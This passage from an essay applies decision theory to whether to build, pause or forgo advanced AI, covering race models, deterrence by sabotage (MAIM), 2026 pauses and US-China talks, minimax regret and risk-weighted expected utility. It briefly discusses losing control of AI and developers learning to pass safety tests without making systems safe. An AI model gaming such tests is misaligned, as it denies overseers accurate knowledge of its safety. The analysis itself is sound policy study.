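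A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The illustrative score of 80 for abstaining alone corresponds to an enmity of 0.2.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two are equal when

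s = μ/(en),

and at that point no team gains by changing its safety level. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyse the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all teams' capabilities. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas with μ set to 1, so that the largest possible difference in capability counts as much as abandoning all precautions.

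| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The model can produce a risk of zero only because it treats full precautions as perfectly safe. Less enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case, while adding teams usually increases it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

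*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper that models an AI race, reports the surprising result that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. A team has a reason to cut corners on safety if it knows it is behind, or if it is ahead and knows a rival is close. The paper considered AI developers at the time close to the safest case, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. OpenAI has since promised to publish regular figures for how well its models predict text, which it considers the nearest thing to a model's IQ, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Regulators would need figures like these to enforce a limit on capability, but according to the paper's model, publishing them could also intensify a race.

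The formulas also imply that a team can sometimes do better by quitting, a case the paper does not discuss. With six teams, an enmity of 0.2 and no knowledge of capabilities, each team chooses a safety level of 0.83 and expects a score of 0.69. If one quits, the remaining five take full precautions, and the quitter scores 0.8. So abstaining alone can be the better choice even when judged by expected score rather than minimax regret.

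The five teams that stay would score 0.84 each, so every team would rather another one quit. Quitting also stops being attractive as enmity (e) rises. In races so crowded that the remaining teams would still skimp on safety, a team gains by quitting only if e is below n/(2n − 1), which is slightly more than a half when there are many teams. A government that regards a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction would therefore stay in the race.

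### The case for staying ahead

High enmity is reasonable if the rival would use advanced AI to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. In 2026 the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, cited a more immediate threat. He said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is a good reason to have strong defensive AI, but it does not show that defence requires racing to superintelligence.

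Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons to avoid a race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But if both assumptions hold, a state that is about to lose the race has a strong motive to attack first. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

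They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. The invented scores below illustrate the difference. Each is one country's average result, after allowing for the chance of disaster.

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 70 | 20 |
| Race | 50 | 30 |

This is a trust dilemma, because each country does best, scoring 70, if both stop. A country that races while its rival stops scores only 50, since the rival might attack or the country might lose control of its own system. If it could win safely and score 90, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would then do better by racing whatever its rival did, but both would end up with 30 instead of 70.

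In the trust dilemma, expected utility favours stopping if the chance that the rival also stops is above one in three. Minimax regret favours stopping, because the largest regret is 10 for stopping and 20 for racing. Maximin favours racing, because the worst result is 30 for racing and 20 for stopping. People often cite maximin in favour of stopping AI, but it can favour a race because it is based only on the worst the rival could do.

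Whether Katzke and Futerman are right depends largely on whether any country could win before its rivals react. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in chips, and a government that believes this may think it can. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A rival with that belief is unlikely to accept defeat without reacting, which supports the trust dilemma interpretation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

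### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain rivals who do not trust each other. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, where one country's attempt at a monopoly gave way to mutual assured destruction, and they expect a similar standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

On this reasoning, a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to disable the project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or other sabotage, because the state's survival is in danger whether or not the rival keeps control of the superintelligence. A state would therefore gain little by bidding for monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation, and that the worst foreseeable outcome is the death of everyone.

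Under MAIM, the score in the trust dilemma table for racing when the rival has stopped is well below 70, because the rival would sabotage the winner. Restraint would then depend on fear, which is easier to create than trust but more dangerous to rely on.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to racing, since each side slows its own work as well as its rival's, but doubts that it could stop AI for good. The paper also warns of military escalation. If developers made their systems very resistant to hacking and sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This is a serious problem because careful developers should be improving their security anyway to prevent theft. Deterrence could allow time for a Pause, but it does not make stopping the better choice under maximin, since a war could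 still end in extinction.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

By December 2026, companies had shown that one of them could pause briefly without waiting for the others. OpenAI said its 11-day pause in September set it back against competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the new model for research that would make later models more capable.

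UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on security by January. The company's shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate caution, because on the same day a broker recommended the shares and they joined a major index.

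A company sacrifices much less by delaying for weeks than for years, so these pauses reveal little about whether it would give up advanced AI while its rivals continued. Employees had described the pressure against doing so in *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September, after Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace, Berkowitz described the four biggest laboratories' agreement with it as a new stance of putting safety before growth, even at some sacrifice. The laboratories had also held private talks about creating a joint safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026).

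Competition law may hinder a joint slowdown, because regulators might treat an agreement between competitors as a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal, UA.News reports. Amodei said in November that only a law could make everyone comply. He proposed that Congress make developers wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. He also wanted the law to forbid training or releasing models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards. OpenAI asked for common standards, so that careful companies would not lose ground to faster ones, but did not say how governments should enforce them.

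An American law could require companies in the United States to pause together, but it could not bind companies in China. During President Trump's state visit to China in May, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). In September they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House statement refers to the technology as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese statement refers to it as AI.

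At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on television, but neither government included it in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

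None of these agreements would slow either country's AI development. McGuire thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. A government choosing in late 2026 therefore could not count on joint abstention, and its realistic alternative to building was to abstain alone or with allies. That could change, since a dialogue of this kind might eventually lead to limits. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

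### How a pause can fail

Even a pause that governments agreed on could go wrong. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several of them involve rivals:

- Work moves to less scrupulous developers, less cooperative countries or secret programmes.
- Governments exempt national security, so AI development shifts to the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work.
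- Some countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating and come into conflict.
- Enforcement requires a powerful apparatus of control, which moves the world towards totalitarianism.
- Accumulated progress in chips and algorithms causes a jump in capability when the pause ends or, in an extreme case, lets people run dangerous models on consumer hardware that nobody can police.

A pause can also come too early. If it doesn't seem to have prevented anything bad, people may refuse to pause later, when pausing would help more.

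Some kinds of pause avoid some of these failures. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. In the race model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader likewise chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A developer with a small lead therefore chooses a low safety level. Bostrom thinks that any current lead is only a few months and that it is unclear who holds it.

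A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings greater risks of bureaucracy, militarisation and permanence. An international ban with strict verification could prevent secret military work, but if the ban turned out to be a mistake, development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom also describes a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

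To verify a long pause, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were idle, find undeclared ones, track chips that companies had moved or rented abroad, and gain access to military projects. Better algorithms are harder to detect, because researchers can develop them without a large training run. Anthropic's small-scale research continued during its delay, and an outsider looking only at large data centres could not have told whether that research was offsetting the delay. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators the same access as employees would help with this inside American companies, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving the other's inspectors such access.

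Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that to share accident reports, both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Verifying a pause would be harder, because countries would have to detect work that someone was trying to hide.

Verification only has to expose cheating early enough for the other side to catch up. In the illustrative trust dilemma, a country that stops while its rival races scores 20. If inspectors discovered the cheating early enough for the country to resume and score 28, expected utility would favour stopping whenever the chance that the rival also stops was above 9 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. With leads of only a few months, inspectors would probably have to discover cheating within weeks.

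## What does minimax regret recommend, and why does the list of options matter?

In the earlier case of a developer deciding whether to race, adding a credible state could reverse what minimax regret recommends. Adding an option can also reverse the recommendation, even if nobody would choose that option. This problem doesn't depend on rivals, so the calculations below return to the worked table, in which one chooser decides for every developer and all the numbers are illustrative.

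### Savage's change to Wald's rule

Savage objected that maximin, Wald's rule, could make evidence useless, as Manski recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019). Suppose doctors know how well an old treatment works and run a trial of a new one. Under maximin, they judge the new treatment by the state in which it helps nobody, so they keep the old one whatever the trial shows. In common kinds of trial, following minimax regret is close to picking the treatment with the better average result. A government that used maximin for AI would have the same problem with safety tests, because only a result that ruled out extinction completely could persuade it to resume development.

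Wald stated his rule in terms of losses. If every state has some option that loses nothing, an option's largest loss equals its largest regret, so Wald's rule and minimax regret agree. They can recommend different options when every option loses something in some states, because regret excludes the loss that no option could have avoided.

In a later preface to *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics, because he had come to think that statisticians should work with personal probabilities.

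### Why missing the gains counts as a loss

With only Build and Forgo available, Build's largest regret was 50 and Forgo's was 90, so minimax regret picked Build. Let f be the value of a world without AI if it holds up, and g its value if it declines. The regret from building an unsafe system is f, because people could have had the world that holds up instead. The regret from forgoing AI is 100 − g if the world then declines, because people could have had everything AI offered. Minimax regret therefore picks Build whenever f + g is below 100.

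If f is 50 and g is 10, the sum is 60 and minimax regret recommends Build by a wide margin. If f is 95 and g is still 10, the sum is 105 and it recommends Forgo. The rule favours building only when the world without AI looks poor compared with the world with it.

### Adding Pause

Suppose Pause scores 90 in Safe, where the delay does a little harm, and 80 in Decline, where it does more. Pause scores 45 in Unsafe, because tests reveal the danger and people give up the technology after some wasted effort. The table gives the regrets in brackets.

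| | Safe | Unsafe | Decline | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 100 (0) | 0 (50) | 100 (0) | 0 | 50 |
| Pause | 90 (10) | 45 (5) | 80 (20) | 45 | 20 |
| Forgo | 50 (50) | 50 (0) | 10 (90) | 10 | 90 |

Pause is not the best option in any state, but its largest regret is only 20, the lowest of any option, so minimax regret recommends it. Maximin recommends it too, because its worst outcome, 45, is better than the worst outcome of any other option. The two rules recommended different options when the choice was between Build and Forgo, but both recommend Pause once it is added as a compromise.

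These results, however, depend on the tests catching every unsafe system. If the tests can miss one, we have to split Unsafe into two states, one where they catch it and one where they miss it. Pause still scores 45 in the first state but 0 in the second, which is now its worst outcome, so maximin recommends Forgo again. Forgo would have yielded 50 in the second state, so Pause's largest regret rises to 50 and it ties with Build under minimax regret. The tie holds whether the tests miss half of all unsafe systems or one in a million.

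A small change in the scores can break the tie. If extinction a few years later counts as even slightly better than extinction now, and scores 1 instead of 0, Pause's largest regret falls to 49 and minimax regret recommends it. Comparing the second-largest regrets also favors Pause, with 20 against 50 for Build. But this method, like leximin, depends on whether the Unsafe state is split. If Unsafe is kept as one column and Pause scores 0 in it, the second-largest regrets are 0 for Build and 20 for Pause, which favors Build.

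### An option nobody chooses

We now return to Build and Forgo and add a long international safety project, in which governments spend decades looking for a different way to build advanced AI before anyone builds it. The project scores 80 in Safe, where most of the delay was unnecessary, and 100 in Unsafe, where it finds a design that works. It scores 5 in Decline, because the damage happens before the project finishes, and the project has used up money that might have limited the damage.

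| Regret | Safe | Unsafe | Decline | Largest | Largest without the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Forgo | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Safety project | 20 | 0 | 95 | 95 | – |

Adding the project changes minimax regret's choice from Build to Forgo, even though the rule does not pick the project itself. The project raises the best available score in Unsafe from 50 to 100, which doubles Build's regret there to 100. Forgo's regret in Unsafe also rises, from 0 to 50, but its largest regret is still 90, in Decline.

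The best option in every state is now worth 100, so each regret is 100 minus the score. In this special case, minimax regret and maximin agree, because the option with the smallest maximum regret is also the one with the best worst score. Maximin ranks Forgo above Build whether or not the project is on the list, since Forgo's worst score is 10 and Build's is 0.

Forgo also loses to each of the other options when only two are available. If the options are Forgo and Build, their largest regrets are 90 and 50. If the options are Forgo and the project, their largest regrets are 50 and 5. Minimax regret recommends Forgo only when all three options are available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives an example in which pairwise choices form a cycle, with each of three options losing to one of the others.

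We therefore can't say how minimax regret ranks Build against Forgo without saying what else is available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single preference order can describe choices that depend on the available options in this way. In its example, a regret minimiser is indifferent between three of four actions, but once one of the three becomes unavailable, she prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

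### Is the independence condition reasonable?

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the classic objection to minimax regret in 1954, with a case in which the rule selects one of four strategies but switches to another when a strategy it had rejected becomes unavailable. He felt that an undesirable strategy "should not have an influence on the choice among the remaining strategies". Decision theorists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed a form of it in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, under which a rejected option cannot become the best one merely because others are added.

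Luce and Raiffa also described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who is offered salmon or steak. He chooses salmon because he doesn't trust the kitchen with a steak. The waiter then remembers that there are also snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he switches to steak because a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook. The switch is sensible because he has learned something about the kitchen, so Luce and Raiffa meant their condition to apply only when the new options give no information about the state of the world.

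Something similar could happen with AI. If governments announced they were ready to start an international safety project, people might infer that officials had seen alarming evidence, and switching from Build to Forgo could be reasonable. But learning does not explain the switch in the table, where the states and the scores of Build and Forgo stay the same.

In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski defends minimax regret against Chernoff, who held that adding an option should not shift a rule's choice from one existing option to another. Manski points out that Chernoff supported this condition only with his own feeling about what a reasonable rule should do. Ken Binmore later sided with Chernoff, while Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that such conditions are not a sound basis for judging a rule without considering the context of the choice. Manski cares most about whether breaking the condition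 makes people worse off. He observes that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some, so these shifts never lead to an obviously wasteful choice.

One can also argue that missed opportunities are real features of a choice. Building a fatal system when a safe design was available is a worse mistake than building one when the only alternative was to give up AI permanently. This seems right about mistakes, and a regulator who has to answer for its decisions might well care about it, but it is harder to accept as a claim about outcomes. In Unsafe, Build kills everybody whether or not governments could have run the project, and the existence of a better option doesn't make the victims worse off. Someone who cares only about how people fare has little reason to count that extinction as a regret of 50 on one list and 100 on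 another.

### What the axioms require

Another way to assess a rule is to find a set of conditions that only that rule satisfies and judge whether they are attractive. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, did this for several versions of minimax regret. According to Anderson and Zachary, eight of his axioms together imply the rule, and two of them are weaker versions of the independence condition. One applies only when there is no uncertainty, so that each option's outcome is the same in every state. The other allows a new option to change the choice among the old ones only if it beats all of them in at least one state.

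Pause and the safety project show what this weaker condition permits. Pause never beats both Build and Forgo in the same state, so adding it left their largest regrets at 50 and 90. The project beats both in Unsafe, so adding it can reverse the order of Build and Forgo. If people expected a pause to produce a safe design as well as a warning, Pause could score more than 50 in Unsafe, and adding it could then reverse that order too.

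Stoye also treats these reversals, which violate independence, as a sign that the chooser faces real ambiguity about the odds. Somebody who had definite probabilities and maximised expected utility would never reverse a choice in this way.

Maximin breaks a different condition, an axiom introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern under which mixing two options with the same third prospect should not reverse the preference between them. Stoye (2011) found that this axiom distinguishes minimax regret from maximin.

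Suppose a fair coin decides who makes policy. If it lands heads, an international body runs the safety project. If it lands tails, a government carries out whichever of Build or Forgo it chose before the toss. The table averages the scores for heads and tails.

| Policy if the coin lands tails | Safe | Unsafe | Decline | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 90 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 25 |
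| Forgo | 65 | 75 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 45 |

Maximin now recommends Build, though it recommended Forgo without the coin. The government's choice matters only if the coin lands tails, and then the government faces the original table. Minimax regret recommends Build with or without the coin, because the coin halves every regret.

Maximin can change its recommendation because of a coin toss that should make no difference, and minimax regret can do so because of an option nobody wants. Expected utility avoids both problems but needs probabilities. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that satisfies the full independence condition is equivalent to ordinary averaging with some set of probabilities. Repairing minimax regret in this way therefore brings probabilities back in.

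### How often do reversals happen?

Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which network projects to start each year and how much generating capacity to secure. Anderson and Zachary call failures of independence "very widespread" in such planning. They support this with examples and proofs but do not count how often real decisions reverse.

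In one of their examples, a planner can carry out any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. Minimax regret selects Y alone. If Z becomes unavailable, it selects X and Y together. Whether X goes ahead therefore depends on whether Z is available, even though the planner would not carry out Z in either case. If three different firms had proposed the projects, the firm behind X would have good reason to keep Z off the list.

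They also prove, more generally, that if an existing option is the unique best in at least one state, someone can always design a new option that makes minimax regret pick the existing one. The new option is extremely good in that state and terrible in the others. Every other existing option then has more regret in that state than the favoured one, and the new option is too bad in the other states to win. In the table with Build, Pause and Forgo, this works for Build and Forgo. The proof doesn't cover Pause, which isn't the best option in any state.

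Minimax regret can still do well when nobody is trying to influence the list. Anderson and Zachary considered random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. Choosing the option with the smallest worst-case cost gave an average cost of 0.343, while minimax regret gave 0.329. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost would give 0.325, the best possible result, so minimax regret came close without using the probabilities. But many of the people who draw up the list of options for AI policy care about the result, so they may try to influence it.

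### How an advocate could steer the choice

An advocate of stopping could propose the safety project, knowing that minimax regret would not select it. An advocate of building could also propose an option that would not be selected. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) gives the example of a robot delivering cakes, of which either one or ten are broken. Continuing gains 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are. Turning back yields 0 in either case, and checking first gains 5,001 or loses 4,999. Minimax regret recommends checking. If the robot is given another option, with twice the gain and twice the loss of continuing, minimax regret recommends continuing without checking, even though it does not select the new option.

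In the AI table, the equivalent might be an all-out programme of AI and space settlement. Suppose it scores 160 in Safe, 0 in Unsafe and 20 in Decline, because its expense leaves too little to prevent the decline. If we add the programme to the list of Build, Pause and Forgo, and assume that tests during the pause are perfect, the choice moves from Pause to Build, because the largest regrets are now 60 for Build, 70 for Pause, 80 for the programme and 110 for Forgo.

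Adding an option that is simply worse than an existing one does not have this effect. *Maximin Safety* (Gulko and Leung, 2015) explains that a dominated option does not have the best score in any state, so it leaves every regret unchanged. For example, minimax regret would not be affected if an advocate proposed a reckless crash programme, scoring 90, 0 and 90, to make Build look moderate.

Adding an inferior option to the list might affect a committee's choice. Gulko and Leung describe an experiment in which 36 per cent of people chose a good pen over six dollars in cash. When the experimenters also offered another group an ugly pen, 46 per cent chose the good pen and 2 per cent chose the ugly one. Minimax regret is less vulnerable than human judgement to this particular trick.

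To guard against manipulation, Anderson and Zachary suggest comparing each option with the median option in each state instead of the best. Adding one option with an extremely high payoff then has less influence on the result. On the list of Build, Forgo and the safety project, the medians are 80, 50 and 10, and the largest shortfalls are 50 for Build, 30 for Forgo and 5 for the project. The project is therefore chosen, whereas ordinary minimax regret would choose Forgo from the same list. An advocate could still move the median by adding many similar proposals.

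### Which options belong on the list?

The broadest list of options would include everything anyone can imagine, such as a perfectly safe AI that arrives tomorrow and scores 100 in every state. Nobody can choose that option, but if we measure regret against it, every regret becomes 100 minus the score. The option with the smallest maximum regret is then the one with the highest worst-case score, so minimax regret gives the same answer as maximin.

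Listing only the options that somebody has formally proposed is easier to check, but it gives the people who write proposals a lot of power and leaves out good options that have no advocates. Omitting Pause from the first worked table was enough to change the minimax regret choice to Build.

Manski writes that the political, economic and physical environment determines which actions are feasible, and decision theory takes the resulting list as given. Feasibility is one of the main disagreements about AI. Amodei called pausing infeasible in November 2026. If he is right, Pause comes off the list and, on these numbers, minimax regret returns to Build. Calling an option infeasible can therefore matter as much as changing its score, and it deserves as much evidence. Feasibility also depends on who is choosing, since a single company can only abstain alone.

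Minimax regret has trouble with options that might not succeed. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that governments would agree to the safety project if somebody proposed it. We could list the attempt as an option and add states in which they agree. But in the state where they would agree and AI is unsafe, Build's regret is 100, the same as if agreement were certain. To avoid this, the chooser must decide how likely success has to be before listing an option, which requires at least a rough estimate of that probability.

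A conditional pause is easier to defend as feasible. Developers continue building until a system reaches an agreed level of danger, then stop until they can show that going further is safe. The capability limits in Amodei's proposed law are similar. A conditional pause should attract wider support than an immediate halt because nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. Safety researchers can also study more capable systems before the stop. But a conditional pause is harder to explain to the public, and developers might learn to pass the tests without making their systems safe.

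A conditional pause might score 98 in both Safe and Decline, because development slows only for the tests, and 45 in Unsafe if the tests work. It would then have a largest regret of only 5 and would dominate Pause, which scores 90 in Safe, 45 in Unsafe and 80 in Decline. If the tests could miss an unsafe system, the conditional pause's largest regret would rise to 50 and it would tie with Build, as Pause did.

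That tie exists only because Forgo is on the list. By late 2026, neither the US nor China had offered to give up advanced AI, so a worldwide Forgo looked about as infeasible as the international safety project. Suppose we remove Forgo and leave only Build and a conditional pause with imperfect tests. This assumes governments would agree to stop once a test had exposed a danger, even though they would not agree beforehand. When the tests miss an unsafe system, both options score 0 and no remaining option would have done better, so neither has any regret in that state. Build's largest regret is 45, in the state where the tests would have caught the danger, and the conditional pause's largest regret is 2.

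## What does risk-weighted expected utility recommend?

Under maximin and minimax regret, a safety test that misses one unsafe system in a million is no better than a test that misses half of them. Under Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, the difference matters a great deal, because the rule uses probabilities. To apply it to an option with any number of outcomes, start with the utility of the worst one. Then add each improvement on that outcome, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the possible utilities from worst to best are u₁, u₂, … uₙ, the option is worth

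u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where Pₖ is the probability of getting uₖ or better.

In *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2017) describes someone choosing between a secure job worth 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20 per cent chance of failing (worth 1), a 50 per cent chance of moderate success (4), a 29 per cent chance of great success (6) and a 1 per cent chance of amazing success (7). On average the start-up is worth 4.01, slightly more than the secure job. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or 3.10, and the secure job is clearly better. For someone who enjoys a gamble, with r(p) = √p, the start-up is worth 4.88.

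If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. The rule becomes maximin if r is 0 for every probability below 1, because only the worst outcome then counts.

Economists usually explain caution by diminishing marginal utility. Somebody may prefer a certain $50 to a coin toss for $100 because the second $50 is less useful than the first. Buchak's utilities already account for this, and r adds further caution about utility itself. With r(p) = p², a coin toss between 0 and 100 points of utility is worth 25 points, even though every point counts equally.

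*The Economics of p(doom)* relies on diminishing marginal utility alone, with a parameter θ that sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility has a ceiling only if θ is above 1, as most estimates for individuals suggest it is. In that case, even unlimited wealth from AI can justify only a limited risk of extinction. The paper warns that θ then determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity will accept. A separate function for risk avoids that problem, but people may disagree about that function too.

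### How much risk is tolerable?

Suppose the probability of Decline is 20 per cent and the probability of Unsafe is x. The utilities come from the worked table and are illustrative. Forgo yields 50 with a probability of 80 per cent and 10 otherwise, so its expected utility is 42. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted expected utility is 10 + 0.64 × 40, or 35.6. Build has an expected utility of 100(1 − x) and a risk-weighted expected utility of 100(1 − x)². Build is therefore better than Forgo when x is below 58 per cent under expected utility, but only when x is below about 40 per cent under risk-weighting.

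| Risk function | Weight on the worse half of outcomes | Value of Forgo | Highest tolerable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 50% | 42 | 58% |
| r(p) = p² | 75% | 35.6 | 40% |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | 82% | 32.9 | 36% |
| r(p) = p^10 | 99.9% | 14.3 | 18% |
| Maximin | 100% | 10 | 0% |

Aversion to risk lowers the tolerable danger here but does not forbid building. It also lowers the value of Forgo, because a world without AI is a gamble too. Many people will find 40 per cent shockingly high, but like the even odds tolerated under expected utility, it comes mostly from the score of 50 for a decent world without AI. With a score of 95 and no possibility of decline, r(p) = p² would halve the tolerable risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent. (The same function allowed an 83 per cent risk when the only thing at stake was the length of people's own lives.)

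If decline were as bad as extinction, with both valued at 0, the risk-weighted threshold would be 43 per cent with r(p) = p². The threshold would fall towards 20 per cent, the probability of Decline, as the chooser became more cautious. An extremely risk-averse chooser would thus compare the probabilities of the two disasters, much as Kavka's principle requires.

The rule also applies to a pause with imperfect tests. Suppose the tests catch half of all unsafe systems. Pause then scores 45 when they catch an unsafe system and 0 when they miss it, with 90 in Safe and 80 in Decline as before. Expected utility favours Build if the chance of extinction is below 37 per cent, Pause between 37 and 68 per cent, and Forgo above 68 per cent. With r(p) = p², these boundaries fall to 23 and 49 per cent. Better tests would make Pause attractive at a lower chance of extinction.

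### Whose attitude to risk?

Buchak thinks a wide range of risk functions is reasonable. Which one a person uses hardly matters for small, repeated gambles. Someone offered a long series of coin tosses, each paying ten dollars for heads, can count on about five dollars a toss, so almost anyone would prefer the series to a certain four dollars a toss. A decision that could end in extinction isn't part of such a series, so reasonable people could disagree about it even if they agreed on every probability and utility.

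In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes a rule for choosing on other people's behalf. We should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She compares this with driving a carpool whose back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off without working belts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late.

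She suggests, speculatively, that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. This weighting is close to r(p) = p^2.5. On the illustrative numbers, a government that followed her principle would therefore tolerate a 36 per cent chance of extinction. Maximin falls outside the reasonable range because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

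Buchak's example is a choice between two climate policies. Unrestricted emissions bring a 5 per cent chance of a disaster worth −10,000 to future people, and otherwise yield 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, but otherwise yields 0. Expected utility favours unrestricted emissions, at −25 against −100. Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p^2.5 strongly favours limiting them, at −248 against −764. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, because both can end in the same disaster.

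Buchak offers this approach as a replacement for the strong precautionary principle, which critics say is unjustified, vague and ignores the downsides of precautions. Her version is based on a general theory of choice, and small changes in the danger never switch its recommendation from doing nothing to doing everything. It also takes the downsides of precautions into account. In the climate example, the limits would stop being worthwhile if unrestricted emissions yielded more than about 1,100 when no disaster occurred. She adds that her rule satisfies the conditions Peterson used against precautionary rules, provided r always rises with p.

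Under Buchak's principle, people can reasonably complain if they suffer because we took a risk, but apparently not if they miss a great benefit because we avoided one. She admits she cannot explain this odd asymmetry. However, a dying patient who misses a cure because of a pause also suffers a bad outcome, and her formula can include that patient's complaint because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes whether action or inaction causes them. The carpool example makes caution look easier than it is, because being late does the passengers so little harm.

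Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, also thinks that choosing for others differs from choosing for oneself, but he concludes that we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare when other people's welfare is at stake. Buchak is more convincing about a single decision that affects everyone at once. If a charity makes thousands of separate choices, its bad luck in some will roughly cancel its good luck in others, but if humanity became extinct, there would be no other people whose gains could offset the loss.

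Buchak leaves open one case that resembles AI development, in which a policy's possible wonderful consequences would go to present people who like risk and its possible terrible ones to future people. She says this raises further questions of distributive justice.

### Insuring against the worst

A cautious chooser cares about which outcomes a project improves as well as how much it improves them on average. Suppose the future has a 10 per cent chance of extinction (utility 0), an 80 per cent chance of being decent (50) and a 10 per cent chance of being superb (100). Each project below adds one point of expected utility.

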